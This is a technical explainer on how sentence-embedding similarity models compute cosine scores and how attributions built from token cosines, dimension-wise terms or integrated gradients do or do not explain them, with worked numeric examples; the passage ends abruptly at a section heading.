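# Explaining sentence similarity scores: token attributions from integrated gradients compared with cosine similarity

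## What does a sentence-pair similarity model compute, and what would explain its score?

A sentence-pair similarity model takes two pieces of text and returns a number for how close they are in meaning. Search engines use such models to match a query with documents that share few of its words, and chatbots use them to find passages to base their answers on. Most of these models turn each text into a sentence embedding, a single vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

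A cosine similarity of 0.82 doesn't show which words produced it. That can matter in law or medicine, where people may need to know why a search system returned some texts and left out others (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026, *Similar, but why?*). Researchers have built several methods that divide the score among words. One family extends integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to its input along a path from an uninformative text to the real one. What these methods can add to the cosine depends on what happens inside the model.

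### From two sentences to one number

Human raters gave the sentences "A cook is making food" and "There is a cook preparing food" 5.0 out of 5 for similarity of meaning (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017, *SemEval-2017 Task 1*). A bi-encoder, also known as a Siamese encoder, runs each sentence through the same network separately.

The software first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the first sentence has five tokens and the second has six, not counting punctuation and the special markers that many models add. The model then looks up an input vector for each token in a table. At this stage, "cook" has the same vector in both sentences.

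Each transformer layer then adds to every token's vector a weighted mix of information from the other tokens in the same sentence, an operation called attention. After a few layers, the vector for "making" also depends on "cook" and "food", and the vectors for the two copies of "cook" have diverged because their neighbours differ. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Google model with 24 such layers and 768 numbers per token.

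The result is still one vector per token, so sentences of different lengths give different amounts of output. Pooling reduces them to one vector. Mean pooling averages all the token vectors, while first-token pooling keeps only the vector at the first position, often a special marker. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two dimensions, that the last layer produces these vectors:

| Sentence | Token vectors after the last layer | Mean |
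|---|---|---|
| A cook is making food | A (1, 1), cook (3, 2), is (1, 0), making (2, 3), food (3, 4) | (2, 2) |
| There is a cook preparing food | There (1, 0), is (1, 0), a (1, 1), cook (4, 1), preparing (2, 2), food (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

The dot product of the two means is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. Their lengths are √8 and √5, so the cosine is 6 / √40, or about 0.95. Some systems report only the dot product, which equals the cosine if the model first scales every embedding to length 1.

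Mean pooling gives each token's final vector the same weight, but the tokens can still differ in importance because their vectors differ in length and direction, and because attention has already moved information between positions. Other models use the vector at a single position instead. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents models from Alibaba that append an end marker to the text and use only the marker's final vector. Attention in these models runs only from each token to earlier ones, so only the marker has access to the whole text. The words influence the cosine through the marker's vector, but their own final vectors are not used to compute it.

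### Reading both texts at once

A cross-encoder takes both sentences as one input, usually with a separator between them, and outputs a score directly, without computing a separate embedding for each sentence. "Making" in one sentence can exchange information with "preparing" in the other from the first layer onward. A bi-encoder processes each sentence separately, and the software compares the two embeddings only at the end.

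A cross-encoder needs far more computation than a bi-encoder when there are many sentences to compare. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared the time each takes to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder has to process all 49,995,000 possible pairs, which would take about 65 hours on the graphics processor they used. Their bi-encoder needed about five seconds to compute 10,000 embeddings and a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines.

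Many search systems use both designs: a bi-encoder finds candidates and a cross-encoder reorders them. Zhang and colleagues' reranking model, for example, receives a query and a document in a single prompt, and its score depends on how likely the model is to continue with "yes" rather than "no". Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that adding a reranker to NVIDIA's newest embedding models improved retrieval accuracy and reduced the number of tokens AI agents used.

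### How the models learn, and where they work

Most current embedding models learn by contrast. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes this as the dominant recipe: training pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. For a query q, a matching text p and a set of non-matching texts n, a basic form of the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) / ( e^(s(q,p)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q,n)/τ) ) ]

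where s is the cosine and τ, the "temperature", sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. With τ = 0.1, one match at 0.8 and one non-match at 0.6, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If the non-match climbs to 0.8 as well, the fraction falls to one half and the loss rises to 0.69. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss over very many examples. EmbeddingGemma and the Qwen3 models both use more elaborate versions of the formula.

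Reimers and Gurevych also tried training the model more directly, by fitting the cosine itself to human similarity ratings. In either case, the training signal applies to whole texts. No label marks "making" as corresponding to "preparing", so researchers have to find out after training which words drive the score.

A recent example is Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, a bi-encoder with mean pooling and 4,096 numbers per embedding. NVIDIA (2026) released it in July for semantic search and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up passages before it answers. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a question about avoiding pollen scores 0.80 with a passage that answers it, 0.11 with a passage on eczema and about zero with two pieces of Python code. Microsoft plans to build its Harrier models into Bing and into services that supply AI agents with information, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's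 Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*. Embedding models are also moving beyond text. In October, Dua and Schechter Vera (2026) introduced a multimodal successor to Google's EmbeddingGemma in *EmbeddingGemma 2*.

Duplicate detection is an older use. The question-and-answer site Quora had over 40 million questions in 2019, and Reimers and Gurevych estimated that a cross-encoder would need more than 50 hours to find the closest match for one new question. With stored embeddings and a suitable index, the same search takes a few milliseconds.

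### Measuring similarity against human judgment

Researchers often use the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) benchmark to check whether scores track meaning. Cer and colleagues assembled it from shared tasks held between 2012 and 2017. It contains 8,628 English sentence pairs from news, image captions and forums, with 5,749 for training, 1,500 for development and 1,379 for testing. Human raters scored each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent in meaning). A 2 means that the sentences share some details but aren't equivalent, as when one describes birds flying out of a nest and the other describes birds flying into it. For the pairs new in 2017, the reference score is the average of five people's ratings.

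The organisers compared systems by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych considered that a poor fit for this task and used Spearman's rank correlation instead. It compares only the order of the pairs. Suppose that four pairs have human ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and a model gives them cosines of 0.90, 0.93, 0.72 and 0.61. The model has swapped the top two. With d for the difference between a pair's two ranks and n for the number of pairs, and no ties, the formula is

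ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

A perfect match in order gives 1, and a fully reversed order gives −1. Papers usually multiply the figure by 100. The model's lowest cosine is 0.61 and the lowest human rating is 0, but this difference doesn't affect Spearman's measure.

Reimers and Gurevych averaged the output vectors of BERT, a general language model from 2018, and got a correlation of 46.35 on the STS benchmark's test set. Training the same base-size network as a bi-encoder on sentence pairs labelled for logical relations raised the correlation to 77.03. Further training on the benchmark's own training pairs raised it to 85.35, compared with 88.33 for a cross-encoder with the same training. In a separate comparison of pooling methods on the development set, models trained directly on rated pairs scored 87.44 with mean pooling and 86.62 with first-token pooling, but only 69.92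 when pooling kept the largest value in each dimension.

The cross-encoder's lead grew on a harder task. Reimers and Gurevych trained both designs on arguments about two controversial topics and tested them on a third, where the larger cross-encoder scored 60.34 and the bi-encoder scored 53.10. They suggest the gap arises because a cross-encoder can compare the sentences word by word, while a bi-encoder has to place each unfamiliar argument correctly in the vector space without access to the other.

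A good correlation does not show how a model arrives at its scores. Cer and colleagues included a baseline that records only which words occur in each sentence and takes the cosine between the two records. It reached an average Pearson correlation of 53.7 across the task's main tracks, which cover several languages. Counting shared words therefore works moderately well on this kind of data, and a more capable model might also rely on shared words for some pairs.

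### Three questions about one score

The 2017 task also includes the pair "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe". The human rating was 1.8, but five leading systems scored the pair between 3.2 and 5.0. Cer and colleagues suspect the systems scored it too high because the sentences have the same content words but combine them into different meanings.

The score is the model's estimate of how similar these texts are. Checking whether that estimate is right requires evidence from outside the model, such as the human rating, and here the systems were clearly wrong. Identifying which tokens raised or lowered the score is a separate task. If a model's high score for the canoe pair came from "man", "dog" and "canoe", an explanation that highlights those words is accurate even though the score is bad. It would also be useful, because a developer could see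 that the model gave little weight to who was carrying whom.

An attribution assigns each part of the input a number for how much that part contributed to the output, according to a stated rule. The rule is part of the definition because different rules can give different values for the same model and sentence. Many rules start from the gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. For the function f(x, y) = xy at x = 2 and y = 3, the gradient is (3, 2), so raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03. Words can't be changed slightly, so the gradient is taken with respect to the numbers in each token's input vector. This gives each token a vector of slopes, which an attribution method has to turn into a single value.

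Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse when judging an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. For the canoe pair, a reader might find an explanation that highlights "with" and "in" convincing, because those words help show that the scenes differ. If replacing them barely changes the model's score, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Agreement with human intuition is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, especially where the model is wrong.

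### Why a pair is harder to explain than a single text

A model that labels a film review as positive or negative has one input, and its output can be explained with one number per word. Even then, the mixing of context makes explanation harder, because the vector at a word's position no longer represents that word alone. Comparing two texts adds another difficulty, because the effect of something in one sentence can depend on what is in the other. Suppose x stands for something in the first sentence and y for something in the second, with x = 2 and y = 3. If the output is f(x, y) = x + y, x contributes 2 and y contributes 3. If it is f(x, y) = xy, the output is 6, and setting either input to zero removes all of it. Multiplying each input by its slope also gives 6 for x and 6 for y, which add up to 12, twice the output. Giving each of them 3 corrects the sum but doesn't show that neither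 produces anything without the other.

The dot product at the end of a bi-encoder is a sum of products, each with one factor from each sentence. So a word like "cook" has no fixed contribution to the score. It may raise the score when the other sentence is about preparing food, but have little effect or even lower it when the other sentence is about tax law. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, conclude that methods which score features one at a time are not enough to explain similarity models, and that an explanation has to score interactions between features of the two inputs.

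In practice that means a table with a row for each token of one sentence and a column for each token of the other. The 2026 toolkit paper by Opitz, Michail and colleagues gives an example that pairs "The dog runs after the kitten in the yard" with a German sentence in which a dog runs after a cat in the garden. The embedding model gave the pair a cosine of 0.82. The toolkit divided that score among all the token pairs, so the table's entries add up to roughly 0.82. A further step, which kept only the strongest links, matched "dog" with "Hund" and "kitten" with "Katze".

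## What does the cosine of two sentence embeddings say about why texts match?

For two embeddings u and v with d dimensions each, the cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Written out, it is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), for i from 1 to d

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) treats each dimension's term in the cosine as its contribution to the score. The two cooking sentences have the embeddings (2, 2) and (2, 1), whose lengths multiply to √40, or 6.32. The first dimension therefore contributes (2 × 2) / 6.32 = 0.63 and the second (2 × 1) / 6.32 = 0.32, which add up to the cosine of 0.95.

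The cosine can be split into one term per embedding dimension, but these terms don't correspond to words. Each coordinate of these embeddings is an average over all the token vectors in the sentence. Expanding the averages would give products between token vectors instead, but attention has already mixed information from other words into those vectors, so the products wouldn't isolate individual words either.

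### Dimensions without names

A sum over dimensions could still be informative if each dimension stood for something, such as food or the number of people, but usually it doesn't. One reason is that the axes are partly arbitrary. Rotating both cooking embeddings clockwise by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 0) and (2.12, −0.71). The cosine is still 0.95, but the first dimension now contributes all of it. A training loss that depends only on cosines is the same before and after the rotation, so it doesn't favor axes that line up with topics.

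Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, argue that models spread linguistic information over weighted combinations of dimensions, which the cosine doesn't detect. They used four general language models to make different vectors for the same sentence, and tested the vectors on 216 linguistic tasks. In two of the models, Electra and DeBERTa, the first-token vector was almost at right angles to the average of the token vectors, yet both did about equally well on the tasks. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together but performed very differently. None of these models was trained for sentence similarity, so the results may not carry over to models that were.

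*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis (ICA) to find axes that are easier to interpret. The method centres the embeddings and rescales them so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally. It then rotates them until the coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. On the new axes, most words have a few large coordinates and many small ones, and a person can name an axis by looking at the words that score highest on it.

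Their main example uses GloVe, an older set of word vectors with 300 dimensions. After the transformation, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. On an axis the researchers call [spectrum], the two words have coordinates of 0.535 and 0.554. Their product, 0.296, is 61% of the cosine. The next largest product is 0.030, on a [chemistry] axis. Principal component analysis, a more common method that picks axes by how much the data vary along them, gives the same total of 0.485, but no single product is nearly as large.

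A test with intruder words suggests that the difference extends beyond one example. The test adds a word from elsewhere to the top five words on an axis and measures how clearly the added word stands out. The ICA axes scored higher than the principal components. The ICA axes also preserved more of the vectors' performance on word-similarity and analogy tasks when the cosine was computed from only a few of the products.

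The method has limits as an explanation. Someone has to name the axes by hand, and some have no evident meaning. The initial rescaling also changes the angles between vectors, so the 0.485 isn't the cosine of the original GloVe vectors. Yamagiwa and colleagues worked mainly with vectors for single words. In GPT-2, where they compared the two words within a sentence, a [light] axis contributed 0.186 to a cosine of 0.576, a smaller share than in GloVe. For a pair of sentences, a large [spectrum] term would indicate a shared theme but not which words it came from.

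Newer work uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an embedding from a small number of features from a much longer list. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to a 1,024-dimensional embedding model, using about 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia. With 32 active features per sentence, the network leaves less than 8% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, so a cosine computed from the features is close to the original but not equal to it. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses the same kind of network to interpret both embeddings and search results.

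*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) splits each token's vector into features before mean pooling, so a sentence's features can be traced to positions in the text. But attention has already mixed information from other words into each token's vector, so a feature at one position may not come from the word there alone.

### When the same model allows different cosines

A more basic objection is that some models don't determine the cosine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) makes this argument about a simple kind of recommender system. The system learns one vector for each user and one for each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Developers then often measure the similarity of two items by the cosine between their vectors, although training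 never used that cosine.

If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first dimension of every film by 3 changes these vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is now 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 8 / 10 = 0.8.

The predictions needn't change, because the first coordinate of each user vector can shrink by the same factor. A user at (6, 1) originally has scores of 7 and 5 for the two films. After the change, the user is at (2, 1) and the scores are still 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The system makes the same recommendations, but by cosine the two films have gone from having nothing in common to being very similar.

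Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the objective. With X for the table of which user chose which item, XA for the user vectors and B for the item vectors, Steck and colleagues compare two common ones:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

In both objectives, the first part measures the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large values, weighted by λ. Stretching the item vectors and shrinking the user vectors replaces A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. This leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged, and Objective 1 depends on A and B only through that product, so its value is the same for every D. Objective 2 penalises the two sets of vectors separately. In the film example, its penalty falls from 41λ to 25λ, so the two versions are no longer equally good.

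If the model has as many dimensions as items, one permissible rescaling under objective 1 makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. When Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the item cosines differed greatly between reasonable rescalings. Objective 2 gives unique cosines, but the researchers leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity.

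### Does the problem reach sentence encoders?

The argument doesn't transfer directly to a bi-encoder trained on cosine. The same network produces both embeddings, so stretching a dimension stretches it in both, and there is no second set of vectors that could shrink to compensate. The contrastive loss described earlier also takes the cosine as its input, so a stretch that moves a pair's cosine from 0 to 0.8 changes the loss.

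In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that if training holds every item vector at length 1, an uneven stretch is ruled out because it would change some of the lengths. Bouhsine adds that scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed the angles between them. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine of 0.8 after scaling. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on cosine as a remedy.

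This reply shows that such a model's cosines are well defined, but not that they measure meaning. Bouhsine also writes that the cosines of sentence encoders trained this way reflect genuine semantic relationships, but that claim needs evidence such as human ratings. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, though they tested only linear models.

The objection is stronger for vectors from inside a network. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible linear map to a hidden layer of two small image classifiers and undid it in the next layer, which left the predictions unchanged. The cosine between two inputs' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average in the classifier of handwritten digits and by 0.05 in the classifier of small photographs. In both, roughly two of an input's ten nearest neighbours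 changed. The averaged hidden states of a general language model are vectors of this kind, because training didn't fix the angles between them.

### A few dimensions can dominate

In the film example, stretching the first dimension by a factor of 10 instead of 3 gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. The second dimension, where the two films have opposite values, now barely affects the cosine.

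Something similar happens in real language models. Timkey and van Schijndel took 500,000 random pairs of token vectors from each layer of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet and averaged each dimension's contribution to the cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single "rogue" dimension, as they call it, contributed at least 99% of the average cosine, out of 768 dimensions. When they removed one rogue dimension from BERT's next-to-last layer, the new cosines accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

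They then set dimensions to zero one at a time to see which ones the models relied on to predict words. The dimensions that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions in the same way, so even a correct list of the largest terms in the cosine can be a poor guide to how the model works. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

However, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that setting all the outlier dimensions to zero together sharply lowers accuracy in most of the newer and larger language models it studies. These dimensions seem to push a model towards predicting a small set of frequent tokens.

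Parupudi (2026) compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. The study classed an encoder as crowded if one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative improved the rank correlation with the datasets' labels over cosine by an average of only 0.001 on the ten well-spread encoders, but by 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. The measures that helped most compare the order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, which keeps one huge coordinate from dominating the score. GPT-2 was the worst case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences.

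To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the top ten from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other measures shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse, which suggests those directions carried useful information. Removing a direction also removes whatever else it encodes, so the test isn't conclusive, but the comparison with random directions makes other explanations less likely.

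Most of the models trained for similarity were well spread, and most of the plain language models were crowded. However, E5-Mistral was crowded even though its training used cosine, and multilingual BERT was well spread without such training. Measuring an encoder's variance is therefore safer than inferring it from the encoder's training.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports a more general improvement with a measure called recos, which gives a perfect score to two vectors whose coordinates rank in the same order, even if the vectors don't point the same way. Recos correlated better than cosine with human similarity ratings across 11 embedding models. This is hard to reconcile with Parupudi's results for well-spread encoders, although Parupudi didn't test recos. Like cosine, recos gives a single number for the whole text.

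### Frequent words look less alike

How often a word occurs in a model's training data also affects the cosine. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared BERT's vectors for the same word in two contexts, such as "avoid" in a sentence about gamblers and in one about a ball. Experts had labelled about 5,400 such pairs as having the same meaning or different ones. They counted a pair as "same" if its cosine passed a threshold of 0.8, tuned on the training data. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% as the same, but only 25% passed the threshold.

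The effect remained when Zhou and colleagues analysed same-meaning pairs separately and controlled for the number of senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. The number of senses could have explained the gap, since frequent words tend to have more of them. The effect also appeared in a second dataset that includes pairs of different words, after they accounted for human similarity ratings.

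They propose a geometric explanation. For each word, they found the smallest ball containing ten of its vectors, and the ball's radius grew with the word's frequency, with a correlation of 0.62 over 39,621 words. If a word's vectors are more scattered, more of them will be at a wide angle to any given vector. They worked this argument out only for two dimensions, and it doesn't explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself across contexts.

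Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, suspected that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words because their vectors are longer. Length alone can't lower a cosine, since doubling a vector also doubles the dot product, so the explanation works only if dot products grow more slowly with frequency than the product of the lengths. Their correction reduces the length used in the formula by an amount that depends on frequency, and it roughly halved the rate at which cosine fell as words became more common. It found 84% of the true matches instead of 75%, but 61% of the matches it reported were correct instead of 64%.

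Both studies used BERT vectors for single words. They show that a low cosine can partly reflect how common a word is, but they don't give the size of the effect for whole sentences in a model trained for similarity.

### What the cosine does well

Within one model, cosine similarity ranks sentence pairs well. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six widely used encoders on the test pairs of the STS benchmark, with the human ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Of these pairs, 24.5% had a human rating of 0.8 or higher.

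| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders' rank correlations are all similar, and e5-base, which has the highest, gives most of the pairs a cosine above 0.8. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of up to 0.76 for some encoders, but about 0.2 for e5-base and gte-base, which means the sentences were barely related. The temperature in the contrastive loss may be part of the reason. E5 was trained with a temperature of 0.01, at which a small difference in cosine is enough to separate a match from a non-match.

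A search engine that returns the ten closest passages uses only the order of the scores, but a program that merges two documents whenever their cosine passes 0.8 depends on the value itself. Tacheny fits a rising curve for each encoder to convert its cosines to the human scale. With an S-shaped curve, between 80% and 85% of the pairs with a converted score of at least 0.8 also had a human rating that high, whichever encoder produced the score. Because the curve always rises, the order of the pairs stayed the same.

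Some disagreement between encoders remains even then, because a rising curve can't change the order in which an encoder ranks pairs of texts. Depending on which two encoders Tacheny compared, they disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of all such comparisons.

### One score, different reasons

Take two pairs of invented embeddings with three dimensions:

- (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a dot product of 4 and a length of √5 each, so their cosine is 0.8.
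- (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2) also have a dot product of 4 and the same lengths, so their cosine is 0.8 as well.

In the first pair the whole score comes from the first dimension, and in the second pair it comes from the third. If the first dimension reflected topic and the third reflected writing style, the first pair might match because both texts are about cooking, and the second because both are written as questions. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone.

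*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using embeddings from the SONAR model. The original sentence says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences, which reverses its meaning, gives a slightly higher cosine of 0.98.

In search, a passage can score well because it answers the question or because it resembles the question on the surface. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compares the scores of pairs of documents designed to differ in specific ways. The retrieval models favoured documents that were short, had the relevant information near the beginning or repeated the query's wording. These features often affected the score more than whether the document contained the answer.

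Some models are built to show the reasons for a similarity score. Opitz and colleagues describe S3BERT, in which parts of the embedding are trained to match measures of aspects of meaning, such as negation or number. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, and a breakdown of the score by aspect shows that the shared concepts raised it while the different numbers lowered it. The developers had to choose the aspects in advance and retrain the model to represent them.

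## Do cosine similarities between individual tokens explain the score?

A common shortcut for explaining a similarity score is to take the last-layer token vectors of both sentences from an ordinary bi-encoder, without retraining it, and compute the cosine between each vector in one sentence and each vector in the other. The results form a table with a row for each token of the first sentence and a column for each token of the second, usually coloured so that high values stand out. For the two cooking sentences, a reader would look for strong colours where "food" meets "food" and "making" meets "preparing".

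A table of cosine similarities between tokens is quick to make and easy to read, but its cells don't add up to the sentence score. Even a corrected version that does add up can attribute the score to the wrong words.

### An exact sum under mean pooling

Let the first sentence have m token vectors a₁ to aₘ, and the second n token vectors b₁ to bₙ. Mean pooling gives the embeddings u = (a₁ + … + aₘ) / m and v = (b₁ + … + bₙ) / n. Multiplying out the dot product of these two sums produces each pair of tokens exactly once:

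u · v = (1 / mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ

Dividing both sides by the lengths of the embeddings turns the left side into the cosine:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (m n ‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two sentences is the sum of the dot products of all their token pairs, each divided by both token counts and by the norms of both sentence embeddings. This is exact for any model that averages its token vectors and compares the averages directly. If the averages include special tokens, the sum must include them too.

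Suppose one sentence has the token vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the other has (2, 0) twice. The averages are (1, 1) and (2, 0). Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are √2 and 2, so the sentence cosine is 2 / 2.83 = 0.707. Of the four token pairs, two have a dot product of 4 and two have a dot product of 0. Dividing each dot product by 2 × 2 × 2.83 gives 0.354, 0.354, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.707.

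The token cosines are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.5. The mean of all pairwise cosines between two sets of vectors equals the dot product of the sets' averages, provided that every vector is first scaled to length 1. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses this identity to save computation. Here the dot product is (0.5, 0.5) · (1, 0) = 0.5. The scaling removes the differences in length between token vectors, and the dot product is not divided by the lengths of the two averages.

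Token cosines leave out the lengths of the token vectors, which can considerably affect the sentence cosine. If the first token were (6, 0) instead of (2, 0), its sentence's average would be (3, 1) and the sentence cosine would rise to 0.949, but all four token cosines would stay the same. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) treats the length of a token's vector as the strength of its meaning. If that is right, a table of token cosines omits the strength of each token's meaning, which mean pooling uses.

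The cooking sentences show how far the two kinds of table can differ. With the invented vectors from before, there are 30 token pairs, and their scaled dot products add up to 0.95. Five of the pairs are:

| Token in the first sentence | Token in the second sentence | Dot product | Contribution to the sentence cosine | Token cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | food | 17 | 0.090 | 0.94 |
| food | cook | 16 | 0.084 | 0.78 |
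| cook | cook | 14 | 0.074 | 0.94 |
| making | preparing | 10 | 0.053 | 0.98 |
| A | a | 2 | 0.011 | 1.00 |

The two articles have the highest cosine but contribute the least because their vectors are short. "Food" and "cook" have the lowest cosine of the five but the second-largest contribution. For a mean-pooled model, colouring by scaled dot product is therefore better than colouring by cosine.

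### High cells between unrelated tokens

A token cosine also needs a baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a model in which the average cosine between random words is 0.99. In that model, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair.

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that random token vectors from the same layer often have cosines above 0.5, and models each vector as a shared direction μ plus random noise. Every dot product in the table then includes the same amount, ‖μ‖², whatever the words are. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise and leaves μ untouched, so longer texts look more alike. If c is the expected squared length of the noise divided by ‖μ‖², two unrelated texts with m and n tokens have a cosine of roughly

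1 / √((1 + c/m)(1 + c/n))

With c = 1, two single tokens have a cosine of about 0.5, and two unrelated ten-token texts have one of about 0.91.

Training for similarity can remove most of this effect. *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2022) compared two mean-pooled models, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with the general language models they came from. After contrastive training, the average cosine between random tokens in the last layer was close to zero. A baseline is therefore most important for language models without this training, and measuring it takes only a sample of random token pairs.

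### Words spread into other positions

Attention mixes context into each token's vector, which is a more serious problem for the table. Suppose a sentence consists of "cook" and "is", with input vectors (4, 0) and (0, 1). The model's only layer replaces each vector with the average of the two, so both become (2, 0.5). If the other sentence has a single token at (1, 0), both cells of the table are 0.97, and so is the sentence cosine. In the exact sum, each word accounts for half the score.

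But setting the input vector of "is" to zero raises the sentence cosine to 1, while doing the same to "cook" lowers it to 0, so all of the similarity came from "cook". The sum is correct for the final vectors, but it misstates how much each word contributed.

How much mixing happens in a real model? Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured it in BERT with 21,723 tokens from a paraphrase dataset. They took the gradient of each token's vector at a given layer with respect to every input token. An input's contribution was the length of its gradient as a share of the total:

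cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

where eⱼ is the vector at position j and xᵢ is the input vector at position i. The median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, about 30% of tokens weren't even the largest contributor to their own vector. Most of the rest came from nearby words, though distant words mattered more in later layers.

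These percentages reflect sensitivity to small changes, not the effect of removing a word. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still several times an equal share.

But Brunner and colleagues also found that a last-layer vector usually retains enough information to identify its input token. They trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the nearest input token in the same text. This identified the right token 93% of the time. The result doesn't make the table reliable, because the table compares the vectors directly, and without the map, tokens became steadily harder to identify after the fourth layer. A vector can also retain enough information to identify its own word while other words determine most of its direction.

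GPT-2 Medium shows the same pattern as BERT. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separates each token's vector in that model into the token's own embedding and what the layers have added from context. The embedding stays at a length of about 3.1, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, which suggests that context overwrites some of the word's identity.

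### Similarity training draws a sentence's tokens together

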